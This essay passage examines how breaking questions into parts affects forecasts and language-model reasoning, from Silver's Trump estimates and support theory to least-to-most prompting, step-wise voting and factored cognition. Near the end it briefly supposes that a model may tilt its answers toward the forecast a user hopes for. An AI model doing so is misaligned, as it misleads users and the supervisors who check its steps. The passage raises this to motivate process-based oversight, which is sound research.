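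Silver's later forecasts fit this explanation. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes him as listing 5% in September, 6% in November, around 7% in early December and 12% to 13% in early January. Iowa had not yet voted in January, so Trump had passed two stages at most, and a 50% chance at each of the four remaining stages would have given him 6% overall. Silver's January forecast was roughly double that, so he had become more optimistic about the remaining stages.

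The comparison with the market still overstates the error, because some of the gap between 25% and 74% reflects information that no one could have had in August. In March, bettors knew how Trump had passed the first four stages, including his margins and which rivals had dropped out. A forecaster in August had to average over every way he might pass them, including narrowly enough to leave him weak.

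Silver himself put less weight on the stages. He wrote that the lack of a statistical model "may have been most of the problem", and that a single nomination is little evidence about a forecasting method. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes his view that 2% or 5% was too low but that 10% or 15% would have been reasonable. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agrees that Silver had no real model and adds that the data had favoured Trump for a long time. According to Morris (2016), FiveThirtyEight had likened Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two earlier candidates whose campaigns failed. A bad comparison like this lowers the estimate for every stage at once. Silver could have kept his six stages and reached 12% by putting 0.70 on each, so the case shows that a chained estimate is sensitive to the probability given to each stage, but not that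 it must be too low.

### Other routes to the outcome

A chain's probability estimate is also too low if one of its stages isn't necessary. Silver's sixth and last stage, the endgame, was a fight at the party convention that would take place if no candidate arrived with a majority of delegates. As Arbital points out, Trump won enough delegates to avoid it, so he never had to pass that stage.

The same two probabilities can give very different answers depending on which events the forecaster treats as required. If Trump must do well in the delegate count and then survive a contested convention, and each has a probability of 0.50, his chance is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. If he has a 0.50 chance of winning outright with a majority of delegates, and otherwise still has a 0.50 chance at the convention, the result is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.75.

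Betfair bettors on 1 April counted both of Trump's routes to the nomination, winning on the first ballot and winning on a later one. They put 63% on a convention with more than one ballot, so his chance of winning on the first was at most 37%. They put his overall chance at 56%, so at least 19 points had to come from wins on later ballots. Silver thought these prices made little sense, because they implied that Trump would often win a multi-ballot convention.

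Yudkowsky does not think neglected routes were critical to Silver's error, but he says he has often seen people overlook routes in other cases. The mistake is easy to make in forecasts about legislation or technology, where the first route that comes to mind is usually the official one. Correcting it may change the estimate only slightly. If the Clean Rivers Bill has a 0.50 chance of passing by the normal procedure and, should that fail, a 0.10 chance of passing as part of the budget act, its total chance is 0.55.

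### Defences of the chain

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. Cryonics is freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed the things that could go wrong, estimated how likely each one was, and multiplied to get an overall chance of success. Yudkowsky called the result an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy.

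In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replies that his probabilities were already conditional. For example, his estimate of the chance that the cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had not already collapsed. He left out other routes because he considered them negligible, and put physical revival of the body at under 0.1%. He also denies that he was a motivated sceptic, saying that he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up.

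A complete and correctly conditioned chain gives the right answer if its inputs are right. Several readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected to the word "fallacy" for this reason. They thought the word let people dismiss an estimate for having stages, without showing which number was wrong. One of them recalled the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project using the method all the time.

The dispute is therefore about whether people can supply the right inputs. Kaufman concedes that it is very hard to imagine three surprising events and fully absorb what they would imply about a fourth, and calls this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He did try to do this. For example, he assigned a low probability to a revived person being too expensive to simulate, because a world that had got that far would probably have cheap and powerful computers.

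Another commenter on the essay doubted that anyone could do this for about 30 events. Kaufman's figures gave roughly a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make nearly all the later obstacles smaller too. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) goes further and claims that the approach gives systematically low answers even when the probabilities are conditional.

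Kaufman also admits to an error unrelated to conditioning. His first version had so many categories for "other" problems that, although each one's probability looked modest, together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He removed most of that probability in a later version, after discussion persuaded him that his list of problems was nearly complete.

Defenders of chains also argue that direct judgment has its own bias. In the conjunction fallacy, people rate a combination of events as more probable than one of the events alone, because the added detail makes a better story. A forecaster might give the Clean Rivers Bill a 0.30 chance of becoming law, but a 0.40 chance that a flood will pollute the drinking water and parliament will then pass the bill. The second figure cannot exceed the first. If the forecaster instead multiplies a 0.10 chance of the flood by a 0.70 chance of the bill passing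 after it, the result is 0.07, and the mistake becomes obvious. So when a chain gives a lower probability than someone's intuition, the intuition may be wrong. Yudkowsky once criticized what he called the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because he thought people were using warnings about the conjunction fallacy to make almost anything look improbable.

### Unpacking an event into cases

Listing necessary stages pushes a probability down, but listing the different ways in which an event could happen tends to push it up. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this effect in *Support Theory* (1994). In their account people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different numbers. A person weighs the support for a hypothesis, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it, against the support for its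 alternative:

judged probability of H = support for H ÷ (support for H + support for the alternative)

Suppose the support for the Clean Rivers Bill failing is 2 and the support for it passing is 3, so the judged probability of failure is 2/5, or 0.40. Someone then describes failure as "a defeat in the lower house, a defeat in the upper house, or a delay past December". Each case brings more evidence to mind, which raises the support for failure to 3 and its judged probability to 3/6, or 0.50. The judged probability of passing falls from 0.60 to 0.50 without any new information about parliament.

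In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the theory on doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians at Stanford. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others saw a list that also named appendicitis and two more diagnoses. "None of the above" averaged 50% on the short list, while the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" added up to 69% on the long one. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

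Being reminded of a forgotten disease could explain that result, but not the next one. The researchers told 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack and asked each one to judge one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
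| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The outcomes exclude one another and cover every case, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. No physician could have forgotten that a patient might live for five years, so Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the excess to attention. The outcome named in the question received extra weight, and the unnamed outcomes received less. The excess appears only when the alternative contains several unnamed cases. When they asked medical students about only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

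Support theory also helps explain the multiple-stage fallacy. A list of six stages that Trump had to pass is a list of six ways he could fail, and Tversky and Koehler found that people judge a hypothesis less probable when the alternative to it is unpacked into specific possibilities. Kaufman reports that Yudkowsky called even his revised cryonics estimate an "unpacking" trick. By the same reasoning, an enthusiast could raise the estimate by listing ten ways revival might succeed.

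Unpacking distorts judgment mainly when people split one side into parts and leave the other whole. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. They do not conclude that people should avoid unpacking, and suggest that spelling out the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis can reduce overconfidence.

### The pull towards equal shares

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found a related effect, called partition dependence, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They propose that people who see a set of possibilities start by giving each the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. With n possibilities, each starts at 1/n, so the analyst who draws up the list influences the answer.

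Fox and two colleagues review the experiments in a chapter of Zwick and Rapoport's *Experimental Business Research* (2005). In one, Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, a group of specialists in this kind of assessment, how many members it would have in five years. Half the participants saw five ranges, with only the highest above 1,000. The other half also saw five, but four were above 1,000. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

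In another experiment, business students gave probabilities for the year-end level of two stock indexes. They knew a fair amount about the American NASDAQ and almost nothing about the Jakarta index. The table shows the median probabilities for the same outcome when it was listed as one option and when it was split into several.

| Outcome | As one branch | As several branches | Weight on equal shares |
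|---|---|---|---|
| Society has more than 1,000 members | 12% (1 of 5) | 27% (4 of 5) | 0.25 |
| NASDAQ closes at 4,000 or below | 25% (1 of 4) | 50% (3 of 4) | 0.50 |
| Jakarta index closes at 4,000 or below | 25% (1 of 4) | 75% (3 of 4) | 1.00 |

The last column treats each answer as a weighted average of the equal share and the person's own belief. This rough calculation from medians shows how knowledge weakens the effect. The students had only the list to rely on for Jakarta, and their median answers match equal shares exactly. The specialists put only about a quarter of the weight on equal shares, but changing the ranges still more than doubled their answer.

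Support theory does not fully account for this. Fox and Clemen asked people for the probability that a school other than Wharton would top the next *Business Week* ranking. Naming Chicago, Harvard and other obvious candidates in the question did not raise the answer, but asking people to assess each school separately, as decomposition requires, did.

Even the wording of a single question can suggest a partition. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked students for the chance that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week, and the median answer was 0.30. When they asked for the chance that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, the median was 0.15. The first wording suggests two possibilities and the second suggests seven, one for each day. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* reports a preregistered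 replication in which most of the effects reappeared but were weaker.

The effect also persists when people bet with each other. The Journalist's Resource describes an experiment where participants traded bets on events such as the temperature in the German city of Münster. The prices implied a probability of 0.354 for 20 to 23.9 degrees and 0.496 for anything warmer, or 0.85 together, but a single bet on more than 20 degrees traded at 0.707. The gap was larger for sports, and larger still for finance.

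These results let us sketch how the form of a split affects a forecast. Suppose a forecaster believes the Clean Rivers Bill has a 0.40 chance of becoming law and, like the students judging the NASDAQ, puts half the weight on equal shares. In each of the two chains, every condition has the same conditional probability, chosen so that the correct product is 0.40.

| Form of the split | Resulting forecast |
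|---|---|
| Three ways of becoming law, and failure | 0.58 |
| Law or no law | 0.45 |
| Law, and three ways of failing | 0.33 |
| Chain of three yes-or-no conditions | 0.24 |
| Chain of six yes-or-no conditions | 0.10 |

In the chains, each condition is a question with two answers, so each estimate moves towards 0.50. This gives some experimental support to Yudkowsky's claim that people prefer middling probabilities. But one forecast in the table is much too high, so the general problem is that the forecast depends on how someone divided the question. A forecaster can test for this by splitting the same question in two ways. If the two forecasts are far apart, the forecaster's knowledge is not determining the number.

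The usual coherence check won't detect this, because each specialist's probabilities can add up to 100% for the list they saw even though they would have been different with another list.

### Point estimates and hidden uncertainty

Multiplying single numbers can mislead in another way, even when each is a fair estimate. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) examine why humans have seen no sign of other civilizations in a galaxy with so many stars. Scientists often approach this question with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the fraction of stars with planets and the fraction of habitable planets on which life appears. They usually enter one best guess for each factor.

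Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the probability that a civilization arises at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 0.2, independently of the others. The best single guess for each is 0.1, which makes the product one in a billion. On that estimate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would contain about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it contains none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

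They then drew each factor at random from its range, multiplied the factors together, and repeated this many times. The galaxy was empty in 21.45% of cases. An empty galaxy had looked impossible, but with the uncertainty included it is about as surprising as rolling a particular number on a die.

The average number of civilizations is 100 in both calculations. In the second, a few draws with very high products account for much of that average, and the expected number is below one in about a quarter of the draws. Published estimates are similarly skewed. When Sandberg and colleagues recombined the values that scientists had proposed for each Drake factor, the mean number of detectable civilizations was 53 million, the median was 100, and the chance of fewer than one was 30%.

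Multiplying point estimates still gives the right probability for a single yes-or-no event if the uncertainties about the factors are independent. In the toy example, the chance of a civilization at any one star is one in a billion whether or not the forecaster uses ranges. Point estimates fail in that example because the question is about all the stars together, and the same unknown factors apply to every star. They also fail for a single event when the uncertainties are linked. In the model of Trump's campaign, an unknown strength affected all six stages, and accounting for it raised the answer from 0.016 to 0.18.

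Questions with a threshold are another case. The estimate was that the upper house needs 15 hours to debate a bill. If 20 hours remain before the recess, the debate will fit, going by the point estimates. Now suppose that each of the three factors in the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, independently of the others. Their product is then typically wrong by a factor of two, and the debate has about a one-in-three chance of needing more than 20 hours. The breakdown is still useful, but the forecaster has to carry the uncertainty through the multiplication to get a probability from it.

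### An experiment on compound forecasts

An experiment can test both views. If the conjunction fallacy badly distorts direct judgments, people should forecast compound events less accurately than simple ones, and multiplying their estimates of the parts should improve their forecasts. If chaining estimates distorts the whole, multiplying should make the forecasts worse.

In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts*, Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) asked 36 people to forecast real future events, both simple and compound. The participants forecast these events directly. They also gave probabilities for single events and for events conditional on others, which the researchers combined into compound forecasts. The direct forecasts were about as good for compound events as for simple ones. The combined forecasts were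 no better than the direct ones, either in calibration or in discriminating between events that happened and events that did not.

Wright and colleagues had expected decomposition to help and took the result as evidence against "divide and conquer". They conclude that direct judgment may be as good as decomposition, not that it is better, so the result does not strongly support Yudkowsky either. The participants were also untrained, so the result is weak evidence about skilled forecasters.

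Calculated probabilities beat direct ones in the general-knowledge experiments in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, which seems to conflict with this result. But those calculations averaged two judgments about the same answer. A compound forecast multiplies judgments about different events, so it doesn't benefit from averaging.

Wright and colleagues also found that the people with the most coherent probabilities were not reliably the most accurate. The response format mattered more, as 29 of the 36 participants were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds. A forecaster who wants to use the odds form of Bayes' rule would do better to state probabilities and then convert them to odds.

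Later evidence on yes-or-no forecasts is thin. niplav expected multiplying a chain of probabilities to do worse than answering directly, but changed position after a small test on GPT-4. niplav now guesses that a chain pushes probabilities towards zero but also makes the forecaster think more carefully, and that the second effect is larger.

Goodwin and Wright's warning about parts that are unfamiliar, complex or too numerous helps to show when breaking a question into parts works and when it doesn't. Kaufman defends chains with the example of a website's conversion funnel, the steps between a visitor's arrival and a purchase. He says that estimating each step works much better than guessing the overall rate. The steps are few and familiar, and a site's records count only the visitors who reached each one, so the rates are conditional without anyone having to imagine that the earlier steps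 succeeded. His cryonics estimate, however, requires about 30 judgments about technologies and institutions that do not exist yet, each on the assumption that everything before it went well.

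## The case for solving subproblems in order

In many mathematics and language problems, as in Kaufman's website example, a person or a model can answer one part before starting the next. Least-to-most prompting is a method for such problems. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* to help models solve problems harder than the examples in their prompts. They took the name from educational psychology, where it refers to teaching a skill through a progressive series of prompts.

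In 2022, researchers usually showed a model how to do a new task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting added the reasoning to each example. It worked well on problems about as long as the examples, but accuracy fell quickly on longer problems.

### How least-to-most prompting works

The method uses a series of calls to the model and needs no training. The first prompt contains examples of problems broken into parts, followed by the new problem, and the model replies with a list of subproblems. A program then sends these back one at a time. Each later prompt contains some solved examples, the subproblems answered so far with the model's answers, and the next subproblem. The program sends the original problem last. For some tasks, a single prompt can cover both splitting the problem and solving it.

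Zhou and colleagues' most striking results came from SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands in simplified English into sequences of actions. One of their examples is "look opposite right thrice after walk". "Opposite right" means turning right twice, and "after" means that the walk comes first. The decomposition prompt splits the command into "look opposite right", "look opposite right thrice" and "walk". The model translates these in order before translating the whole command.

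| Subproblem | Earlier answers it uses | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| look opposite right | None | turn right, turn right, look |
| look opposite right thrice | "look opposite right" | (turn right, turn right, look) × 3 |
| walk | None | walk |
| look opposite right thrice after walk | "look opposite right thrice" and "walk" | walk, then (turn right, turn right, look) × 3 |

The last row recombines the parts, and the model can get this step wrong even when every part is right. The best model failed on only 13 of the long test commands. In seven of these it treated "after" as "and", which in this example would mean looking before walking. In the other six it misread "twice" or "thrice" following the word "around".

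### Why the gains were so unequal

The table compares the two methods on code-davinci-002, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. In the last-letter task, the model joins the last letters of a list of words, so "think, machine, learning" becomes "keg". DROP consists of questions about numbers in a passage of text, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems.

| Task | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
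|---|---|---|
| SCAN, commands longer than those in the training set | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| Last letters, 4 words | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| Last letters, 12 words | 31.8% | 74.0% |
| DROP, football passages | 59.6% | 73.4% |
| DROP, other passages | 74.8% | 82.5% |
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| GSM8K, two-step problems | 76.7% | 74.5% |
| GSM8K, problems with five or more steps | 39.1% | 45.2% |
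| GSM8K, all problems, with prompts tuned to the task | 68.6% | 68.0% |

The SCAN comparison is well controlled because both methods used the same 14 translated commands as examples, and only least-to-most prompting added the decomposition. Longer prompts do not explain the last-letter result, because chain of thought still got only 38.4% of the twelve-word lists right with eight examples instead of two.

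Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to how easy the problems are to split. Every SCAN command breaks up by the same few rules, and a list of words always splits into lists that grow by one word, so a handful of examples is enough to show the pattern. Each word problem, however, needs its own plan. The model could solve nearly every GSM8K problem it had failed once the researchers wrote the decomposition by hand. They point out that someone who has split a mathematics problem into parts they can solve has essentially solved it. Their prompt for word problems also didn't work for splitting questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which need a different kind of subquestion. In one DROP failure, the model merely reworded a question about how many cities a French commander had destroyed on his way to Constantinople instead of breaking it up.

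The method also helped most when the test problems were longer than the examples. The simple GSM8K prompt contained one example, a two-step problem. With that prompt, least-to-most prompting did slightly worse than chain of thought on two-step problems and better on problems with at least five steps. With longer examples taken from GSM8K, few test problems needed more steps than the examples, and the overall advantage disappeared.

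People supplied much of the insight behind the best results. The researchers chose the SCAN examples to cover the full meaning of the command language, much as Armstrong and colleagues had written the parts of the tobacco question for their students. The 99.7% accuracy therefore shows that a model could follow a good decomposition, but it is weaker evidence that the model could find one itself.

*Reason from Future* (2025) criticizes the method for fixing its list of subproblems at the start, before the model has any intermediate results. The list may therefore be wrong or incomplete, and the model never revises it.

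### Self-ask and the compositionality gap

In self-ask, which Press and colleagues also proposed in 2022, the model writes each follow-up question after answering the previous one, instead of working through a fixed list. It continues until it can answer the original question. Press and colleagues designed the method for questions that combine two facts. For example, naming the capital of Hamlet's country requires the facts that Hamlet was prince of Denmark and that the capital of Denmark is Copenhagen.

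Earlier work found that GPT-3 models often answered both parts of a question correctly but got the whole question wrong. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the compositionality gap as the share of examples where this happens, and reports that newer models have it too.

As an example, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gives figures for three small models answering 20 two-part questions without intermediate reasoning steps.

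| Model | First part right | Second part right | Whole question right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19 | 20 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20 | 20 | 11 |

Qwen's gap is therefore 8 out of 20, or 40%. A typical mistake was to stop halfway and answer "Denmark". Twenty questions are too few for a precise estimate, and a different wording of the whole question raised Qwen's score from 12 to 14. The gap also varies with the task. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports gaps of up to 18% for models that had answered both subquestions correctly.

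Studies of models' internal workings suggest a reason. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a model often retrieves the connecting fact, such as Denmark, in its early layers but does not use it in later layers. Self-ask gets around this because the model writes "Denmark" into its context and can then answer an ordinary question about Denmark's capital.

Part of the gap may arise simply because models do not reliably know the individual facts. *Composition Collapse* (2026) argues that a model can answer a subquestion correctly once, then fail the whole question because it does not recall the fact again, not because it cannot combine two facts. The study therefore first checks that a model gives the same answer when the wording changes. This matters for self-ask, which can help a model use facts it knows but cannot make its sub-answers reliable.

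### How errors build up

When a model passes its answers on from step to step, it also passes on its mistakes. Suppose each step is right with probability p, errors are independent, and nothing corrects them. Then

P(all n steps right) = pⁿ

With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. For 1,000 steps it is about 0.00004.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how many steps a model can take before its chance of success falls to a given level s:

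n = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, the number rises to about 693, and at 99.99% to about 6,931. The improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it allows a task ten times as long with the same odds of success.

The last-letter results roughly follow this pattern. If a twelve-word list takes eleven steps, each adding one letter, least-to-most prompting's 74.0% accuracy on those lists corresponds to 97% accuracy per step. Its 94.0% on four-word lists corresponds to 98% per step, so the steps stayed about equally reliable as the lists grew. By the same calculation, chain of thought's accuracy per step fell from 94% on four-word lists to 90% on twelve-word lists.

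To some researchers in 2023, the decay in accuracy on larger problems seemed to be a basic limit of language models. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimization problem. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and accuracy fell towards zero as the problems grew. The paper also compared the models' working with the correct steps. Correct operations on wrong earlier results were usually more common than new mistakes, so the models could often do a single step but were working from wrong inputs.

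They also found signs that the models were matching patterns instead of calculating. In one set of multiplication problems of a size not in the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. Those models are now several generations old, so the accuracy figures shouldn't be taken to describe current ones.

The mathematics in *Faith and Fate* is still useful because it allows for recovery. Let ε be the chance that a correct result goes wrong at the next step, and c the chance that a step turns a wrong result back into the right one. If both stay constant,

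P(right after n steps) = c/(c + ε) + ε/(c + ε) × (1 − ε − c)ⁿ

Without recovery, c is 0 and this is the original formula, (1 − ε)ⁿ. Dziri and colleagues assumed that c was much smaller than ε, since a model that started from a wrong number would reach the right one only by luck. But a model that checks its work can raise c. With ε at 0.01 and c at 0.05, the chance of being right after 100 steps is 0.83 instead of 0.37, and it stays close to 0.83 however many steps follow. Even a model that is slow to correct its errors will be right more than half the time, as long as c is larger than ε.

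### Errors that breed more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant, as the formula pⁿ requires. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers, then supplied words one at a time and asked for a running total. The models only had to look up each number and add it, without outside knowledge or a plan of their own. Nearly all got the first step right, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

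Accuracy fell as the task went on, only partly because the context grew longer. The researchers edited the record of a model's earlier answers to vary the number of errors. When the record was fully correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more mistakes the researchers inserted, the more new mistakes the models made, including the larger models. A chain of n subquestions in one context can therefore do worse than pⁿ, where p is the accuracy of the first step.

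Reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer, did not have this problem. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 when the earlier answers were full of errors as when they were all correct, possibly because the models did not refer back to them. Removing the earlier turns from the context also helped models without reasoning, which is one argument for answering subquestions in separate contexts.

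Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could complete in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could complete no more than six. Among the leading reasoning models of September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120, Grok 4 completed 384, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error every 10,000 steps. The task is easier than many real ones because the numbers can be added in any order and each step is the same.

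### Voting at every step

A system can also correct a model's errors from outside the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier that year, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had reported that reasoning models fell to near-zero accuracy on large versions of puzzles like this. Sinha and colleagues thought the models knew the plan but made mistakes carrying it out, since they first followed it correctly for many moves.

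Meyerson and colleagues made each move a separate task. A call to the model included the rules, a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong votes go to the same alternative, which is the worst case, then

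P(step right after voting) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The chance of completing n steps is this figure raised to the power n, instead of p raised to the power n. The table shows the effect for a model that is right 99% of the time.

| Required lead | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 0.37 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.36 | Almost 0 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
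| 4 | Almost 1 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

Each vote added to the required lead cuts the error rate per step by a factor of about 99, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the experiment, a lead of three was enough for GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning, to complete all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

Each vote must cover only a few steps. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly increased the number of additions a model could complete in one reply. Meyerson and colleagues' analysis suggests why. When each vote covers many steps, few attempts get every step right, and the computation needed to find agreement grows exponentially with the number of steps per vote.

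The method also needs a model that is right more than half the time in the worst case, where its wrong answers are all the same. If such a model is right 40% of the time on some step, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its accuracy to 23%. This can happen even when average accuracy is high, because some steps are unusually hard. To reduce the risk, the system threw away replies that were too long or in the wrong format, which tended to go with confused reasoning, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

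Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the definition of a step. Their result shows how reliably a system can carry out a known decomposition, and they leave finding a good one largely to future work. They acknowledge that a short computer program could also solve the puzzle, but their aim was to test the models' reliability.

### Decomposition inside reasoning models

Reasoning models now split problems up without a special prompt. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on 100 examples from each of four tasks. The model typically defined the problem, broke it down and worked towards a first answer, then reviewed its work one or more times before deciding. During these reviews, it often reconsidered a decomposition it had already examined, or started a new one and abandoned it. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) treats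 subgoal setting as one of four key habits in such reasoning, along with checking results, backtracking after errors and working backwards from the goal.

These habits include the ones that least-to-most prompting lacked, since a reasoning model can revise its list of subproblems when an intermediate result shows the list was wrong. They do not guarantee a good decomposition. The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) notes that models may skip necessary subtasks or add irrelevant ones. Revision can also waste effort. *The Illusion of Thinking* found that on easy puzzles, models often reached the right solution early and then explored wrong ones.

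If a model already decomposes problems unprompted, an instruction to do so may hinder it. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on 100 hard problems from the BeyondAIME mathematics benchmark. They ran each method 20 times per problem.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Repeatedly refining its own solution | 73.2% |
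| Solving a "stepping stone" question first | 72.8% |
| Majority vote of three attempts | 70.0% |
| Model alone | 69.8% |
| Least-to-most prompting | 64.2% |
| Writing a plan, then solving | 60.7% |
| Solving a similar problem first, in one prompt | 58.6% |

All three older prompting methods lowered the model's score, least-to-most prompting by 5.6 percentage points. In the stepping-stone method, the model writes an easier related question, such as a special case, solves it separately, and then receives that question and its solution along with the original problem. This method raised the score by three points, a small difference on 100 problems, and individual stepping stones ranged from very helpful to harmful. The experiment used only one model and one set of problems, but it directly tests least-to-most prompting on a model that reasons at length by default.

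Other tests also suggest that the choice of prompt matters less than it used to. *OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference between widely used chain-of-thought prompts on science olympiad problems that each include several images. However, a version of Qwen3-VL trained for long reasoning beat the ordinary version by about ten points.

GSM8K, where least-to-most prompting reached 62.4% in 2022, now leaves little room for improvement. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, reports that GPT-5 got 96.4% right when simply asked to think step by step. A longer prompt with strict rules, such as a ban on outside knowledge, lowered this to 94.0%, although it had helped the older GPT-4o on a sample of 100 problems. The rules were not mainly about decomposition, so this is only indirect evidence about subquestions, and Khan ran each problem only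 once.

Explicit decomposition can still help a reasoning model that handles a task badly. *D-CORE* (2026) describes an example in which Qwen3-8B, a small model, had to use software tools to carry out a request. When it worked on the whole request at once, it wrote 1,616 tokens of reasoning. When the researchers had it split the request into three subtasks and gave it these one by one, it used 799 tokens and produced the correct result. They report that such splits do not always succeed, so they trained models to make better ones.

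Less guidance may also be enough. *One More Question is Enough* (2025) trained a model to write supporting questions for quantitative problems in specialist fields, rewarding it only for improving the final answers. The model learned to ask short questions, and a single well-chosen question worked better than several detailed steps of guidance.

### Tasks with an answer key

Nearly all of these experiments use problems whose answers a researcher can check, and in those with the largest gains, the rule for recombining the parts is also known. A SCAN command specifies the order of its actions, and a running total needs only addition. But the Clean Rivers forecast has no sub-answers that can be checked in October, and someone has to decide how the informative subquestions bear on the main question.

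The formula pⁿ also means something different in a forecast. In the Towers of Hanoi, p is the chance that the model's move is right, and one wrong move spoils the solution. In the chain for the bill, the multiplied numbers are the chances of events, and an imperfect estimate of one causes only a limited error in the forecast. Correcting the upper house's chance of agreeing from 0.70 to 0.75, for example, changes the forecast from 0.50 to 0.54. Voting is also less useful, since repeated agreement on 0.70 does not make it a good estimate.

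The experiments on least-to-most prompting also measured accuracy, not calibration. The 74% accuracy that Zhou and colleagues reported on twelve-word lists would be the same whether the model was 74% or 99% confident in each answer.

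## The case for answering subquestions in separate contexts

In least-to-most prompting, each prompt includes all the model's earlier answers. Factored cognition instead gives whoever answers a subquestion as little other information as possible. The idea comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Ought, a nonprofit that studied it with people and later with language models.

### Small tasks that someone can check

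Suppose a supervisor must decide whether to trust a model's forecast of 0.50 for the Clean Rivers Bill. The supervisor won't learn the outcome until December but can check within minutes who chairs the environment committee and how that person voted on the last water bill. Ought's *Factored Cognition* distinguishes outcome-based systems, which developers train on final results, from process-based systems, in which people understand the steps and supervise them directly. People can supervise the process even when nobody can score the result. Supporters of factored cognition would give up some accuracy for this, because a slightly worse answer may be more useful than a better one if a supervisor can inspect every step behind it.

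Keeping the context small makes the inspection more reliable. If the context shows which forecast the user hopes for, this may influence the model's answer to every subquestion without appearing in any written step. A model given only the subquestion cannot be influenced in this way.

Christiano made factored cognition part of a training plan called iterated distillation and amplification. A person with little time answers a question by delegating subquestions to copies of a model. Developers then train the model to imitate this team's answers, and the improved model does the delegated work in the next round. If each worker can ask two subquestions, n rounds of training approximate a tree of about 2ⁿ workers, each doing only a small task. The plan requires data on how people think in explicit steps with narrow contexts, which Ought set out to collect.

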